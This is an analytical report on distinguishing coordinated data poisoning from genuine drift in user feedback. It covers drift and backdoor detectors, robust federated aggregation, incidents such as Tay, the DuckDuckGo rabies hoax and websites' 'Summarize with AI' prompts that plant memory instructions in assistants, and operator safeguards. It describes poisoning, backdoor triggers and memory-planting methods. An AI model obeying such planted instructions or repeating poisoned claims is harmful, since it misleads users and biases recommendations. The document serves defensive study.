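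An alarm can also help the attacker. Detectors typically have a warning level, at which the system starts saving recent examples and training a replacement model on them, and a drift level, at which it switches to the replacement. If an attack set off the alarm, the replacement has learned from a period when the attacker was unusually active. In malware detection, operators may even select the most unusual samples for retraining, as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

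*Online AutoML* (2026) compared drift alarms with poisoning attacks on a system that classifies traffic from internet-connected devices. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with attacks, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

Describing a change in more detail can narrow the possible explanations. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, observes that most definitions of drift do not specify which part of the process behind the data has changed. In Barboza's simulations, changes in different parts of that process left different patterns. A chatbot operator could check whether people are asking different questions or rating the same answers differently, but either a coordinated campaign or a news story can cause both kinds of change.

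### Drift that an attacker fakes

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish valid concept drift from adversarial concept drift, in which an attacker injects false data that look like a real change. They describe two forms. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual examples, for instance by reversing their labels, which can slow or distort a model's adaptation to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern, so they are harder to dismiss as noise. They can trigger a false alarm or cancel out the model's adaptation to real drift.

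The researchers built a drift detector designed to withstand poisoning. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses examples and then reconstructs them. If it starts reconstructing new examples badly, they probably differ from those it learned from. The detector follows the trend in reconstruction error from batch to batch, and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the next one. To protect against poison, it limits the influence of extreme examples on its training, and it estimates which parts of an example are corrupted and ignores them.

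They tested it on six artificial and six real data streams, each with one million to 9.6 million examples. No real streams with known attacks of this kind were available, so they added the attacks themselves, either by giving false labels to 5–25% of the examples or by inserting 10 to 100 bursts of 250 artificial examples. For comparison, they ran the same classifier with five existing detectors.

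As the share of false labels rose, the classifier's accuracy with the older detectors approached random guessing on many streams. With the new detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even when 25% of labels were false. The bursts did more damage, and the researchers report that the older detectors ended up worse than random guessing. The paper's summary measure of robustness is confusing because its formula defines a loss, while its tables treat higher values as better. However, the accuracy results also favour the new detector.

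The detector's success depends on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift becomes more and more common in the stream, while attacks come and go and make up only a small part of the data. Their attack bursts met this condition, since even 100 of them made up at most 2.5% of a stream. The attacker also did not adapt to the detector.

Neither half of the assumption is reliable for user feedback. Suppose 250 real customers spend one afternoon voting down a shopping assistant's answers about a faulty kettle. Their votes are few, consistent and close together in time, like one of the artificial bursts, and the experiments did not test whether the detector would ignore honest bursts. If an attacker's accounts voted every day for a year and gradually increased in number, their votes would look more like real drift.

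Yudin, Reddy and colleagues assume instead, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, that a backdoor is fragile. They considered a model already poisoned to classify malicious network traffic as harmless whenever the traffic contains a hidden trigger. They replaced parts of each sample with random values and measured how much the model's output changed. If the replacement damages the trigger, the model should often reverse its decision. Its output should change less for unfamiliar but legitimate traffic.

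One test left Gmail out of the training data to represent drift. At one noise level, the output changed by about 225% on average for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25–75% for familiar harmless and malicious traffic. An earlier detector, designed only to find poison, had an error rate of 72% on the Gmail test. The new method's best cut-off was a change of about 140–160%, so it might still mistake some honest Gmail traffic for poison.

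This is one of the few methods that researchers have tested on poison and drift together, but it works only for attacks with a trigger. If a campaign gets a chatbot to say falsely that a village hotel has closed, the claim appears in answer to an ordinary question, so there is no trigger for random noise to damage.

### When honest users differ

Much of the recent work on unusual contributors concerns federated learning, in which many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains on its own data and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates. The server must distinguish odd updates sent by attackers from those sent by honest clients with unusual data.

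Some recent methods are not designed to separate poisoning from drift. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) uses the same test of "client drift" for malicious clients and honest ones with labelling errors or changed data. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) lists sensor drift, changed surroundings and corrupted input as possible reasons for an unusual update. These methods are enough for an operator who only wants to know which clients to investigate.

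Others treat a deviation as evidence of an attack. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) looks for sudden jumps in the error that each client reports. In its experiment, a client that began falsifying its reports stood out clearly from clients whose reported errors were stable. But an honest hospital that bought a new scanner might also report a sudden jump. *GShield* (2025) compares updates with a learned baseline of benign behaviour. Although it describes its defence as free of assumptions about how clients' data are distributed, the defence must assume that honest clients will resemble the baseline. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this kind of assumption unavoidable. *FedGuard* (2025) notes that defences based on similarity or on a small set of trusted data become much less effective when clients' data differ greatly.

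Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. "Byzantine" clients are ones that may send anything at all, whether through malice or malfunction. If they make up a share δ (delta) of all clients, then for any training method there are cases in which the remaining error is at least proportional to

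δ × ζ²

where ζ² (zeta squared) measures how much honest clients' updates differ from their average. Longer training does not reduce this error.

For example, suppose a video site has ten equally large groups of viewers. In nine of them, 40% of votes on cooking clips are thumbs-up, and in the tenth, 90% are. The right average is 45% if the tenth group is honest and 40% if it consists of attackers. The site has the same data in both cases, so it must give the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points in at least one case. This unavoidable error grows as the tenth group's votes differ more from the others'.

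Methods that favour typical updates can fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others and different clients holding different digits. When the server took the median of the clients' updates, the model learned only the two or three most common digits. In a second test, with all digits equally common, 5 of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. The server could not filter out the copies because they were identical to real updates.

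| How the server combines updates | Accuracy with rare digits and no attackers | Accuracy with 5 copying clients | The same attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Median of each number in the update | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median, the point closest to all updates overall | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Krum, which picks the most typical update | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

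The paper's remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying one of these rules, so that unusual honest data are less likely to be ignored every time. *Fixing by Mixing*, a later analysis from 2023, found that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences between updates at all, and that groups of two can double the share of the rule's inputs that contain an attacker's contribution.

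Karimireddy and colleagues also found an exception to their limit. If a model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest clients' updates eventually shrink toward zero, and an attacker's updates stand out. This may work when users teach a chatbot about different subjects, but it would not work when they disagree about the same answer, because no single answer can fit both sides.

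### What user identities add

Knowing which votes came from the same person gives an operator more evidence. *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) studies how much this helps. A contextual bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses an option for a user in a given situation, such as a video for someone who has just searched for "soup", and learns from the user's response. In the paper's model, most users have the same tastes, but a fraction α may respond in any way and may coordinate. The paper calls these users adversarial, although they include people who just like different things.

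Suppose 90% of users approve of the best video 55% of the time and every other video 50% of the time. The other 10% want to hide the best video's advantage, so they approve of it only 5% of the time. Its overall approval rate is then 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.50, the same as any other video's. If the site ignores users' identities, the best video's advantage disappears.

With identities, the site can see after 100 such votes per user that most people approved about 55 times and a few about five times. More careful attackers can vary their votes so that the whole collection of individual histories looks like coin tossing. But Kwon and colleagues proved that this disguise works only up to a certain number of votes per user. Apart from logarithmic factors, a program needs at least

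min(S, A) × α²/ε²

interactions with each user to find a nearly optimal policy, where S is the number of situations, A is the number of options and ε is the permitted loss in average approval. If the adversarial share doubles, this minimum quadruples. Recruiting more users does not remove the requirement unless their number becomes astronomically large. A new subject on which each person votes once or twice is therefore a bad case for the operator.

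The researchers' own method compares individual users' averages and limits the effect of extreme ones. In simulations with 20% adversarial users, it beat both a program that ignored identities and one that learned about each user separately. It avoids accusing anyone because it never determines who is adversarial, but people with unusual tastes still get recommendations designed for the majority.

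### Changed minds or new accounts

Identities also allow the operator to split a shift into changes among existing users and the arrival of new ones. In the diet example, suppose 10,000 people rated the answers in the first week and 2,000 of them approved. All of them vote again in the second week. Two very different events could raise approval to about 26%:

| | Established raters change their minds | New accounts arrive |
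|---|---|---|
| Established raters who approve, before | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |
| Established raters who approve, after | 2,600 of 10,000 (26%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |
| New accounts that approve | None | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Total approval, after | 2,600 of 10,000 (26%) | 2,800 of 10,800 (25.9%) |

In general, if new accounts cast a share w of the votes,

total rise = (1 − w) × rise among established raters + w × (new accounts' approval − old approval)

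In the second case, w is 800/10,800 = 0.074. The established raters contribute nothing to the rise, and the new accounts contribute all of it, 0.074 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.059.

An operator cannot safely conclude that the first case is drift and the second is poisoning. For example, if a newspaper praises the diet advice and links to the chatbot, 800 enthusiastic readers may open accounts and approve of the answers, which would produce exactly the numbers in the last column.

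Aged accounts cause the opposite mistake, in which an attack looks like ordinary people changing their minds. Of the 10,000 established raters, 8,000 disapproved in the first week. If an attacker buys or hijacks 600 of those 8,000 accounts and uses them to approve, the result matches the first case.

The split can also miss people who leave. If about 2,300 of the 8,000 critics stop voting and nobody else changes, approval rises to 2,000/7,700, or 26%. The operator should therefore compare the same people in both weeks and separately count those who voted in only one. The critics may have given up on the chatbot, in which case approval rose because dissatisfied users left.

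Splitting the shift shows the operator which accounts' sign-up and device records to check next. But the operator cannot tell for certain from those records whether real newcomers came on their own or because someone asked them to.

### Retraining without a group

An operator that suspects a group can retrain the model without the group's data and compare the two versions. It should also retrain without random groups of the same size, because training involves chance and removing any data may change some answers. If the answers about the diet change only when the suspected group's data is removed, the group's votes probably caused the shift.

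This measures the group's effect, which helps the operator estimate how much damage a campaign could have done, but it does not measure intent. Under Khaddaj and colleagues' definition, a rare dog breed and a planted trigger can both be strong features because few other examples teach the model the same thing. Similarly, removing the votes of patients who corrected an outdated dose might change a chatbot's answer as much as removing the votes of the single attacker who taught a model about imaginary "wags". The retrained model would be worse without the patients' votes and better without the attacker's. The operator can check the dose against a medical source, but many votes concern taste or tone, where no such source exists.

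A small effect does not show that the group is innocent either. In the image experiment where 5% of the pictures were poisoned, adding one more poisoned picture to a random half of the data made no difference, because the others had already taught the model the trigger. If a campaign has 80 accounts and the operator removes only the 40 it has found, the other 40 may be enough to keep the planted answer in place. Honest users who copied the campaign's visible votes would have the same effect. The models trained with and without the 40 known accounts would then give the same answer, and the operator might wrongly conclude that those accounts had been harmless.

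## What do documented incidents show?

Publicly known incidents seldom come with the records an investigator would want. Usually the operator issues a short statement and journalists describe the strange output, but nobody releases the votes or messages that led to it. Outsiders can often work out how the input reached the system, though they usually have to take the operator's word on whether the senders were organised.

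### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft blamed organised users for its chatbot Tay's behaviour from the start. A spokesperson described "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but had overlooked this attack.

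Lee did not explain the vulnerability. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* reported that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the words and added them to its vocabulary. Only adding the words to its vocabulary would count as learning. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) attributes some of the offensive tweets to such requests and others to Tay itself. But even Tay's own remarks could have come from its original training text or from the conversation it was in. Tay is a standard example of data poisoning, but poisoning may have been only part of what happened.

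There is little public evidence that the abuse of Tay was organised. Journalists found posts on the forum 4chan that encouraged people to provoke Tay, but Microsoft did not publish the number of accounts involved or any shared instructions. The main rival explanation is ordinary trolling. Tay replied in public, so other users could see from each offensive answer that the trick worked and how to do it. As in Granovetter's riot, a few people could have started this and a large crowd could have followed without any plan. Both explanations may be partly right, with a small group from 4chan coordinating and a larger crowd copying them.

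Scholars writing about Tay have mostly discussed its design. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argued that developers who release learning software to the public should anticipate this kind of abuse and are responsible for what follows. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, attributed Tay's behaviour jointly to the program and its users. *Tay*, a Harvard essay on crowdsourcing, suggests that Microsoft invited misuse by presenting the chatbot as entertainment, and that a crowd with a common purpose, such as advancing AI research, might have behaved better.

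These accounts help explain why the abuse worked, but they don't show whether the abusers were organised, because a badly protected chatbot is equally open to a coordinated campaign and to many pranksters acting separately. Microsoft had the messages that could have settled the question. It also had a reason to prefer the word "attack", although Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee one.

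### Gmail's spam filter

It is much clearer how attackers tried to influence Gmail's spam filter. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who then led Google's research on abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large malicious attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this model skewing, because the attacker tries to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it blocks.

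This is data poisoning in the strict sense, because the false reports were meant to become training labels. But Bursztein does not explain how Google identified the groups, how many accounts took part, or whether the filter's decisions changed. The word "attempts" may mean that Google's defences held, or only that Google noticed the false reports.

Honest users could produce a smaller version of the same pattern. During the shopping season in many countries, from late November to the new year, companies send more promotions and people move some of them out of the spam folder. But seasonal shopping does not explain well why masses of accounts would approve messages that almost nobody else wants, and Google could also check sign-up, device and connection records. Google's attribution is therefore plausible, but no outsider can verify it. An attacker who cast only a few votes a day would also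 not show up in the count.

Bursztein also warns that when hundreds of fake likes appear on a photo, its owner did not necessarily buy them. Google had seen countless cases in which attackers boosted innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people penalised. So an operator who has proved that votes were organised, and knows who gained from them, may still not know who organised them.

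### DuckDuckGo and r/poisonai

In the DuckDuckGo case, the purpose was public. The Reddit group r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June, according to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Its members post absurd falsehoods, such as that US regulators have legally classified a vanilla soy latte as three-bean soup, in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In the replies, everyone pretends to believe the posts.

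One favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and some members extended it to President Donald Trump. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* quotes a post claiming that Trump had died of rabies on Sunday, 7 June, after catching it from Vance.

Later that month, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, presented the story as fact. It gave the date and added invented details about the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it did not mention Trump.

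The false story reached the answer through retrieval. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and uses a language model to write an answer from them, so nobody had to train a model on the story. Ferdinand (2026), in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, notes that there is no evidence that any model's parameters changed, and describes the case as poisoning of sources. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, notes that DuckDuckGo also relies on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and it corrected the result.

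The wording of the search, shown in a screenshot as "when did trump die of rabies", helped produce the false answer. Hardly any accurate page contains those words together, so a search for them tends to return false pages, much as a few votes can dominate the ratings of a subject that nobody else rates. A search for what Trump did that week would have returned thousands of accurate pages.

Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI. No published account establishes whether its owner belonged to the Reddit group or a program copied the story. If a program copied it, the second "source" appeared without anyone deciding to support the hoax. Ferdinand warns that ten pages repeating one lie are not ten independent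 sources. Votes in an information cascade can mislead in the same way.

It is unclear how organised the group was. Its members were real people who shared a stated aim, and AdNews calls the result a "synchronised attack". But a popular joke can spread through a forum without instructions, and members may have repeated the rabies story because earlier versions had amused them. In that case, they shared an aim but settled on the target by imitating one another.

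The AI's poor handling of sources may also explain its answer. Dellinger blames both this and the campaign, and the irrelevant ABC citation supports the claim of poor handling. Getting an AI to repeat a false story also doesn't take 45,000 people. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a journalist who published a false web page about being a champion hot dog eater. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the story. The success of a planted story is therefore not evidence that a group planted it.

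### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that began in early January 2026, tries to corrupt the data used to train AI models. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, can follow the links and download a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays a claim from The Register's source that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

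The public appeal and the shared supply of bad code are the evidence of organisation. A website owner can answer the appeal without ever contacting another participant.

The project's effect is unknown, and no one appears to have published a measurement linking a model's errors to it. Landymore wrote at the launch that nobody could yet tell how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the material. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August, describes a growing movement and the filtering that makes its task difficult.

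Poison Fountain drew inspiration from research on how little malicious data an attack can need, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. That research supports the project less than it seems to, because the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues planted a response to a single rare phrase. Poison Fountain's supporters want models to write worse code in general, so their examples compete with all the correct code on the web.

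Even if a model got worse, it would be hard to attribute the decline to Poison Fountain. Public code contains many accidental bugs, and the company that trained the model may also have changed its training method or mix of data. To show that Poison Fountain was the cause, the company would have to find the project's files in its training data and compare the model with one trained without them.

### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

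Many companies can use the same trick without working together. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described one example in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The instruction may influence later answers on different subjects if the assistant stores it in its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations.

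Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools can generate the buttons, so a marketing department can add one without technical skill.

The wording of the prompts makes the intent plain, but the findings include no evidence of a common organiser. Each company promoted itself. They most likely used the same tools and read the same marketing advice, which makes this a corrupting but unorganised case. A detector that searches for accounts with a shared target could miss it, because it would find 31 different targets. A detector that searches for similar wording might find nearly identical prompts and wrongly infer a single campaign, as it could have done with the people who all used the app "Backfire Trump".

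A planted memory affects one user's assistant without changing the model's weights, so this is poisoning only in a loose sense. The success rate is also uncertain. The researchers counted attempts, and Microsoft had already added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, that stopped some previously reported behaviour.

There is similar doubt about whether "coordinated" is the right word for the promotional posts on Reddit's r/biohackers forum. The OECD describes them as a coordinated campaign but attributes them to "companies and marketing agencies". Each agency may well coordinate its own accounts, but if the agencies work for competing clients, the posts as a whole are closer to the result of separate businesses discovering the same tactic.

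### Grievances, fans and drivers

Coordinated feedback can also be sincere. In one of the worst abuses of feedback that Bursztein recalls from 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in the Google and Apple stores, after accusing CNN of threatening to expose the man behind a video mocking the network. The reviewers were apparently angry at CNN, but their ratings did not reflect whether the app worked.

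Review bombing, a wave of negative ratings, is harder to dismiss when the complaint is about the product. In January 2021 the trading app Robinhood stopped customers from buying shares in GameStop and several other companies while the prices were soaring. Angry users gave the app one star. Google, whose rules forbid coordinated or inflated reviews, removed about 100,000 negative ones. Calls to leave bad reviews had circulated online, so some of the wave was organised. But blocking customers' purchases arguably justifies a bad rating, and many users could have reached that view on their own.

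In May 2024, players of the game *Helldivers 2* left more than 200,000 negative reviews in a few days on Steam, an online game store. Sony, the publisher, had announced that players would need a PlayStation Network account, which people in many countries could not open. Sony soon dropped the requirement. A recommender that discarded the reviews as an attack would have missed a real problem with the game.

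Valve, which runs Steam, adopted a different test in 2019. Its staff judge whether a wave of reviews is about something that affects how happy future buyers are likely to be with the game. If they decide the wave is off-topic, they leave the reviews on the page but exclude everything posted in that period from the game's score. Valve therefore doesn't have to decide whether reviewers are organised or sincere, but honest reviews from the same period don't count towards the score either.

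In fan campaigns, followers of K-pop groups publish guides on how to play a new song so that streaming services and charts will count the plays. The fans are real and like the song, but their play counts overstate how often they would have listened without the guide. A recommender that treats each play as spontaneous interest will therefore overestimate the song's appeal to everybody else.

In the #DeclineNow campaign, workers tried to change what a system learns about the price of their labour. Drivers for the US delivery company DoorDash can refuse any order, and DoorDash tends to raise its offer when they do. Organisers of a Facebook group urged thousands of drivers to refuse any order paying less than about seven dollars.

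Suppose drivers normally accept 60% of five-dollar offers. If a fifth of the drivers join the campaign and refuse all five-dollar offers, acceptance falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%. It would fall by the same amount if fuel prices rose and a fifth of the drivers each decided independently that five dollars was no longer worth the trip. The coordination is easy to prove because the organisers recruited in public. The campaign's effect on pay is harder to prove because the number of orders, the number of drivers and customers' tips also change, and outsiders don't have DoorDash's records.

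### Deception, organisation or harm?

People who agree on the facts of these cases still disagree about which of them are attacks. Wilkowski (2026) notes in *AI poisoning* that a common definition of AI poisoning leaves out motive. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places poisoning in a tradition of civil disobedience and sabotage that includes bus boycotts and hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. Thomson, a visual communication researcher, defends artists who poison images as responding to an intrusion on their moral rights. Wilkowski, however, finds it hard to regard such tricks as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

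An operator needs a more practical line, and could draw it at deception, organisation or harm:

| Case | Deception about who is acting | Organisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | No public evidence | Asserted by Microsoft, extent unknown | Racist messages in public |
| Gmail | Likely, but Google gave no details | Yes, according to Google | More spam, if it had worked |
| r/poisonai | None known | Open but loose | A false report of a death |
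| Assistant memories | Real companies, hidden instructions | No common organiser known | Biased recommendations |
| Robinhood reviews | Unknown | Partial | Lost business, though perhaps deserved |
| #DeclineNow | None known | Open | Higher costs for DoorDash, higher pay for drivers |

Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the best-known attempt to prohibit coordination only when it is deceptive. The company defines this behaviour as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central to the operation. Such a rule is attractive because staff can enforce it without judging anyone's opinions. They need evidence that accounts are fake, so an unpopular movement whose members use their own accounts does not break the rule.

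This rule probably wouldn't cover r/poisonai or the 4chan reviewers, unless fake accounts turned out to be central to what they did. Meta found the rule too narrow. In September 2021 it announced measures against "coordinated social harm", meaning networks of mostly real users who work together to break its rules, and removed accounts and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement opposed to Covid restrictions.

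An operator could apply the deception test to content as well as accounts, which would cover the rabies story. But the operator would then have to decide what is true, and the test would also catch satire. Google's advice to put glue on pizza, for example, began as a joke that was not meant for a machine.

An operator can count a thousand coordinated votes as weaker evidence than a thousand separate ones without accusing anybody of lying, because organised voters don't err independently. But people often organise because their individual complaints have achieved nothing, and a test based on organisation alone would class the patients' association and the DoorDash drivers as attackers but not the 31 companies, which each acted for themselves.

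Online manipulation campaigns also vary in how organised they are. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) examines three cases. In the first, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as American activists in arguments about Black Lives Matter. In the second, government-funded media and sincere activists supplied one another with material to discredit the White Helmets in Syria. In the third, an online community sustained conspiracy theories about disasters and attacks largely on its own. The paper concludes that orchestrated operations remain hard to distinguish from spontaneous crowd behaviour, partly because they recruit people who don't know they are taking part.

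This finding weakens the deception test as well as the organisation test. In the White Helmets case, an investigator who looked at one sincere activist would have found a real person with an honest opinion and learned little about the operation the activist was helping. The finding also suggests judging a campaign as a whole before judging its participants. The r/poisonai members who invented the story, the site that copied it and a reader who later repeated it in good faith contributed to the same false answer in very different ways.

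One reason to focus on harm is that subscribers whose newsletter disappears into the spam folder lose the same thing whether a rival hired the accounts that marked it as spam or a few annoyed strangers did it. A focus on harm also covers changes that involve no organiser or fake accounts, such as GPT-4o's flattery. TechRadar warns of collateral damage from poisoning campaigns, and a protest aimed at an AI company may do the most harm to a user who trusted a wrong answer.

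Whether #DeclineNow causes harm depends on whose interests count, because DoorDash's higher costs are the drivers' higher wages. If the operator alone decides, it will be tempted to classify anything expensive as an attack. The definition of data poisoning has the same weakness. Read literally, it covers #DeclineNow, because DoorDash would presumably rather not learn to pay more. Yet a driver who refuses a five-dollar order is being truthful about the terms on which they will now work, even if they would have accepted that order before joining the campaign.

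## What should an operator do while the cause is uncertain?

An operator usually has to act before anyone knows what caused a shift, because the next training run may be hours away and the evidence may take weeks to collect. The best choice depends on how likely coordinated poisoning is and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### A decision rule

In this invented example, hostile campaigns cause 2% of the unusual shifts in users' votes on a chatbot. A detector flags 80% of these shifts and 5% of all others. Out of 1,000 shifts, campaigns cause 20, and the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 other shifts. A flagged shift therefore has a 16/65, or about 25%, chance of coming from a campaign.

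Suppose also that learning from a campaign costs 100 units, delaying honest input costs 10, and banning honest users costs 500. Let p be the probability of a campaign, and assume that holding back the data or banning the accounts would prevent all the damage. Holding back the data is better than learning from it if

100p > 10(1 − p), which means p > 9%

and banning the accounts is better than learning from them if

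100p > 500(1 − p), which means p > 83%

If there is a 25% chance that the data is poisoned, the expected loss is 25 from learning from it, 7.5 from holding it, and 375 from banning the users. The alarm is therefore strong enough to justify holding the data, which the operator can reverse, but far too weak to justify punishing users with a ban.

A second test as good as the first would raise the probability from 25% to 84%, just enough for a ban, if the two tests' errors are independent. The errors are not independent if both tests look for votes cast at similar times, because one news story can cause a false positive in both.

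The result also depends on how common campaigns are. If they cause only 0.2% of shifts, the chance that an alarm is due to a campaign is 3%, and even a delay does more harm than it prevents. Operators rarely know this rate, since their records do not include the campaigns they missed. The harm from a delay also varies by subject. A week's delay hardly matters for cooking clips, but it could harm patients if the votes correct an outdated dose. If a delay would do as much harm as learning from an attack, the operator should hold the data only when the chance of a campaign is above 50%, and would do better to have a pharmacist check the answer the same day.

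### Limits that need no diagnosis

Some precautions reduce the damage whether a shift comes from a campaign, from emergent drift or from the system itself. The simplest is to cap each account's influence. If a chatbot's operator counts at most three votes per account on one subject, the attacker who taught a model about imaginary "wags" with 200 votes would need 67 accounts for all of those votes to count. An honest enthusiast also loses some influence, but keeps the account. The separate cut-off for each user that protected a simulated video recommender is a very strict cap, because each user's reports affect only that user's own feed.

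The choice of algorithm can also limit an attacker's influence. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) found that common nearest-neighbour recommenders, which suggest what the most similar users liked, can be highly susceptible to manipulation. It also found that a class of linear algorithms was relatively robust.

Delayed learning means storing new votes for a while before training on them, so the operator can delete a vote before any model has learned from it. A low learning rate reduces the effect of each false vote, but the vote still affects the model immediately. Delaying learning helps only if somebody investigates or new evidence arrives in the meantime.

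A fixed test set contains questions and approved answers that users cannot influence. It can catch a general decline in the model's answers, or a false answer on a subject that staff thought to include. But it becomes outdated. If a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a medicine, a model that has correctly learned the new dose will fail the old test. Staff therefore have to check whether the model or the test is wrong before they block a release.

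A staged release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first, limits how many people a bad version can reach, but it may not reveal a narrow planted change. If a planted answer appears in one of every 100,000 conversations and the first stage covers 50,000 conversations, the chance that it appears even once is about 39%. The operator also needs a measure of quality other than the feedback the model was trained to increase, as OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o showed.

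Companies can also introduce a whole feedback system in stages. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, people in sixteen Latin American countries can sign up to write and rate notes, but Meta will consider publishing the notes there only when it is confident that the product works well. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board, which advises Meta, recommends leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that Meta's safeguards work. The Board argues that the system assumes that contributors are independent and rate in good faith.

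Rollback requires old versions of the model and a record of which data trained each one. Restoring an old version does not remove the suspicious votes from the log, so the next training run will bring the change back unless the operator excludes them. Rollback also undoes whatever the model had learned from honest users since that version, which the operator can recover by retraining the old version on the data that nobody suspects.

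An operator can check user feedback against the opinions of trusted raters, a group that an attacker cannot easily join. The raters may be employees or users picked at random. Suppose approval of a chatbot's diet advice rises from 20% to 26% among people who choose to vote, but stays at 20% in a random sample of users. The voters then differ from users in general, because of either a campaign or a group of enthusiasts. With 400 people in the sample, the standard error is two percentage points, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The check works less well on obscure subjects, since 400 random users may know nothing about a village hotel.

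### The influence limiter

A fixed cap limits a careful rater's influence as much as a vandal's. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter instead lets raters earn influence by improving the recommendations. They introduced it in 2007 and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

For each user who receives recommendations, the system records how every other person's rating of an item changes its prediction of whether this user will like it. When the user later rates the item, the system raises the other person's credit if their rating improved the prediction and lowers it if their rating made the prediction worse. Everyone starts with a small credit. The system reduces the effect of each new rating so that, if the rating turns out to be wrong, the damage will not exceed the rater's current credit.

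Suppose a video site predicts a 50% chance that Dana will like a clip. It measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she likes the clip and 0 if she does not. Ann likes the clip, and without a limit her rating would raise the prediction to 90%. If Dana then disliked it, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. But Ann has a credit of only 0.05, so the limiter lets her rating raise that error by at most 0.05, to 0.30, and the prediction rises only to about 55%. If Dana likes the clip, the error falls to about 0.20 and Ann's credit nearly doubles.

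The operator chooses two numbers, n and c, and gives each account a starting credit of c/n. Each account can then do at most c/n net damage, so an attacker with n accounts can do at most c in total across all items. With squared error, a damage of 1 is equivalent to changing one prediction from certain and correct to certain and wrong. Resnick and Sami proved this guarantee under mild technical assumptions about the attack, and it holds no matter how few honest raters there are. Raters who want to maximize their influence also do best by rating honestly.

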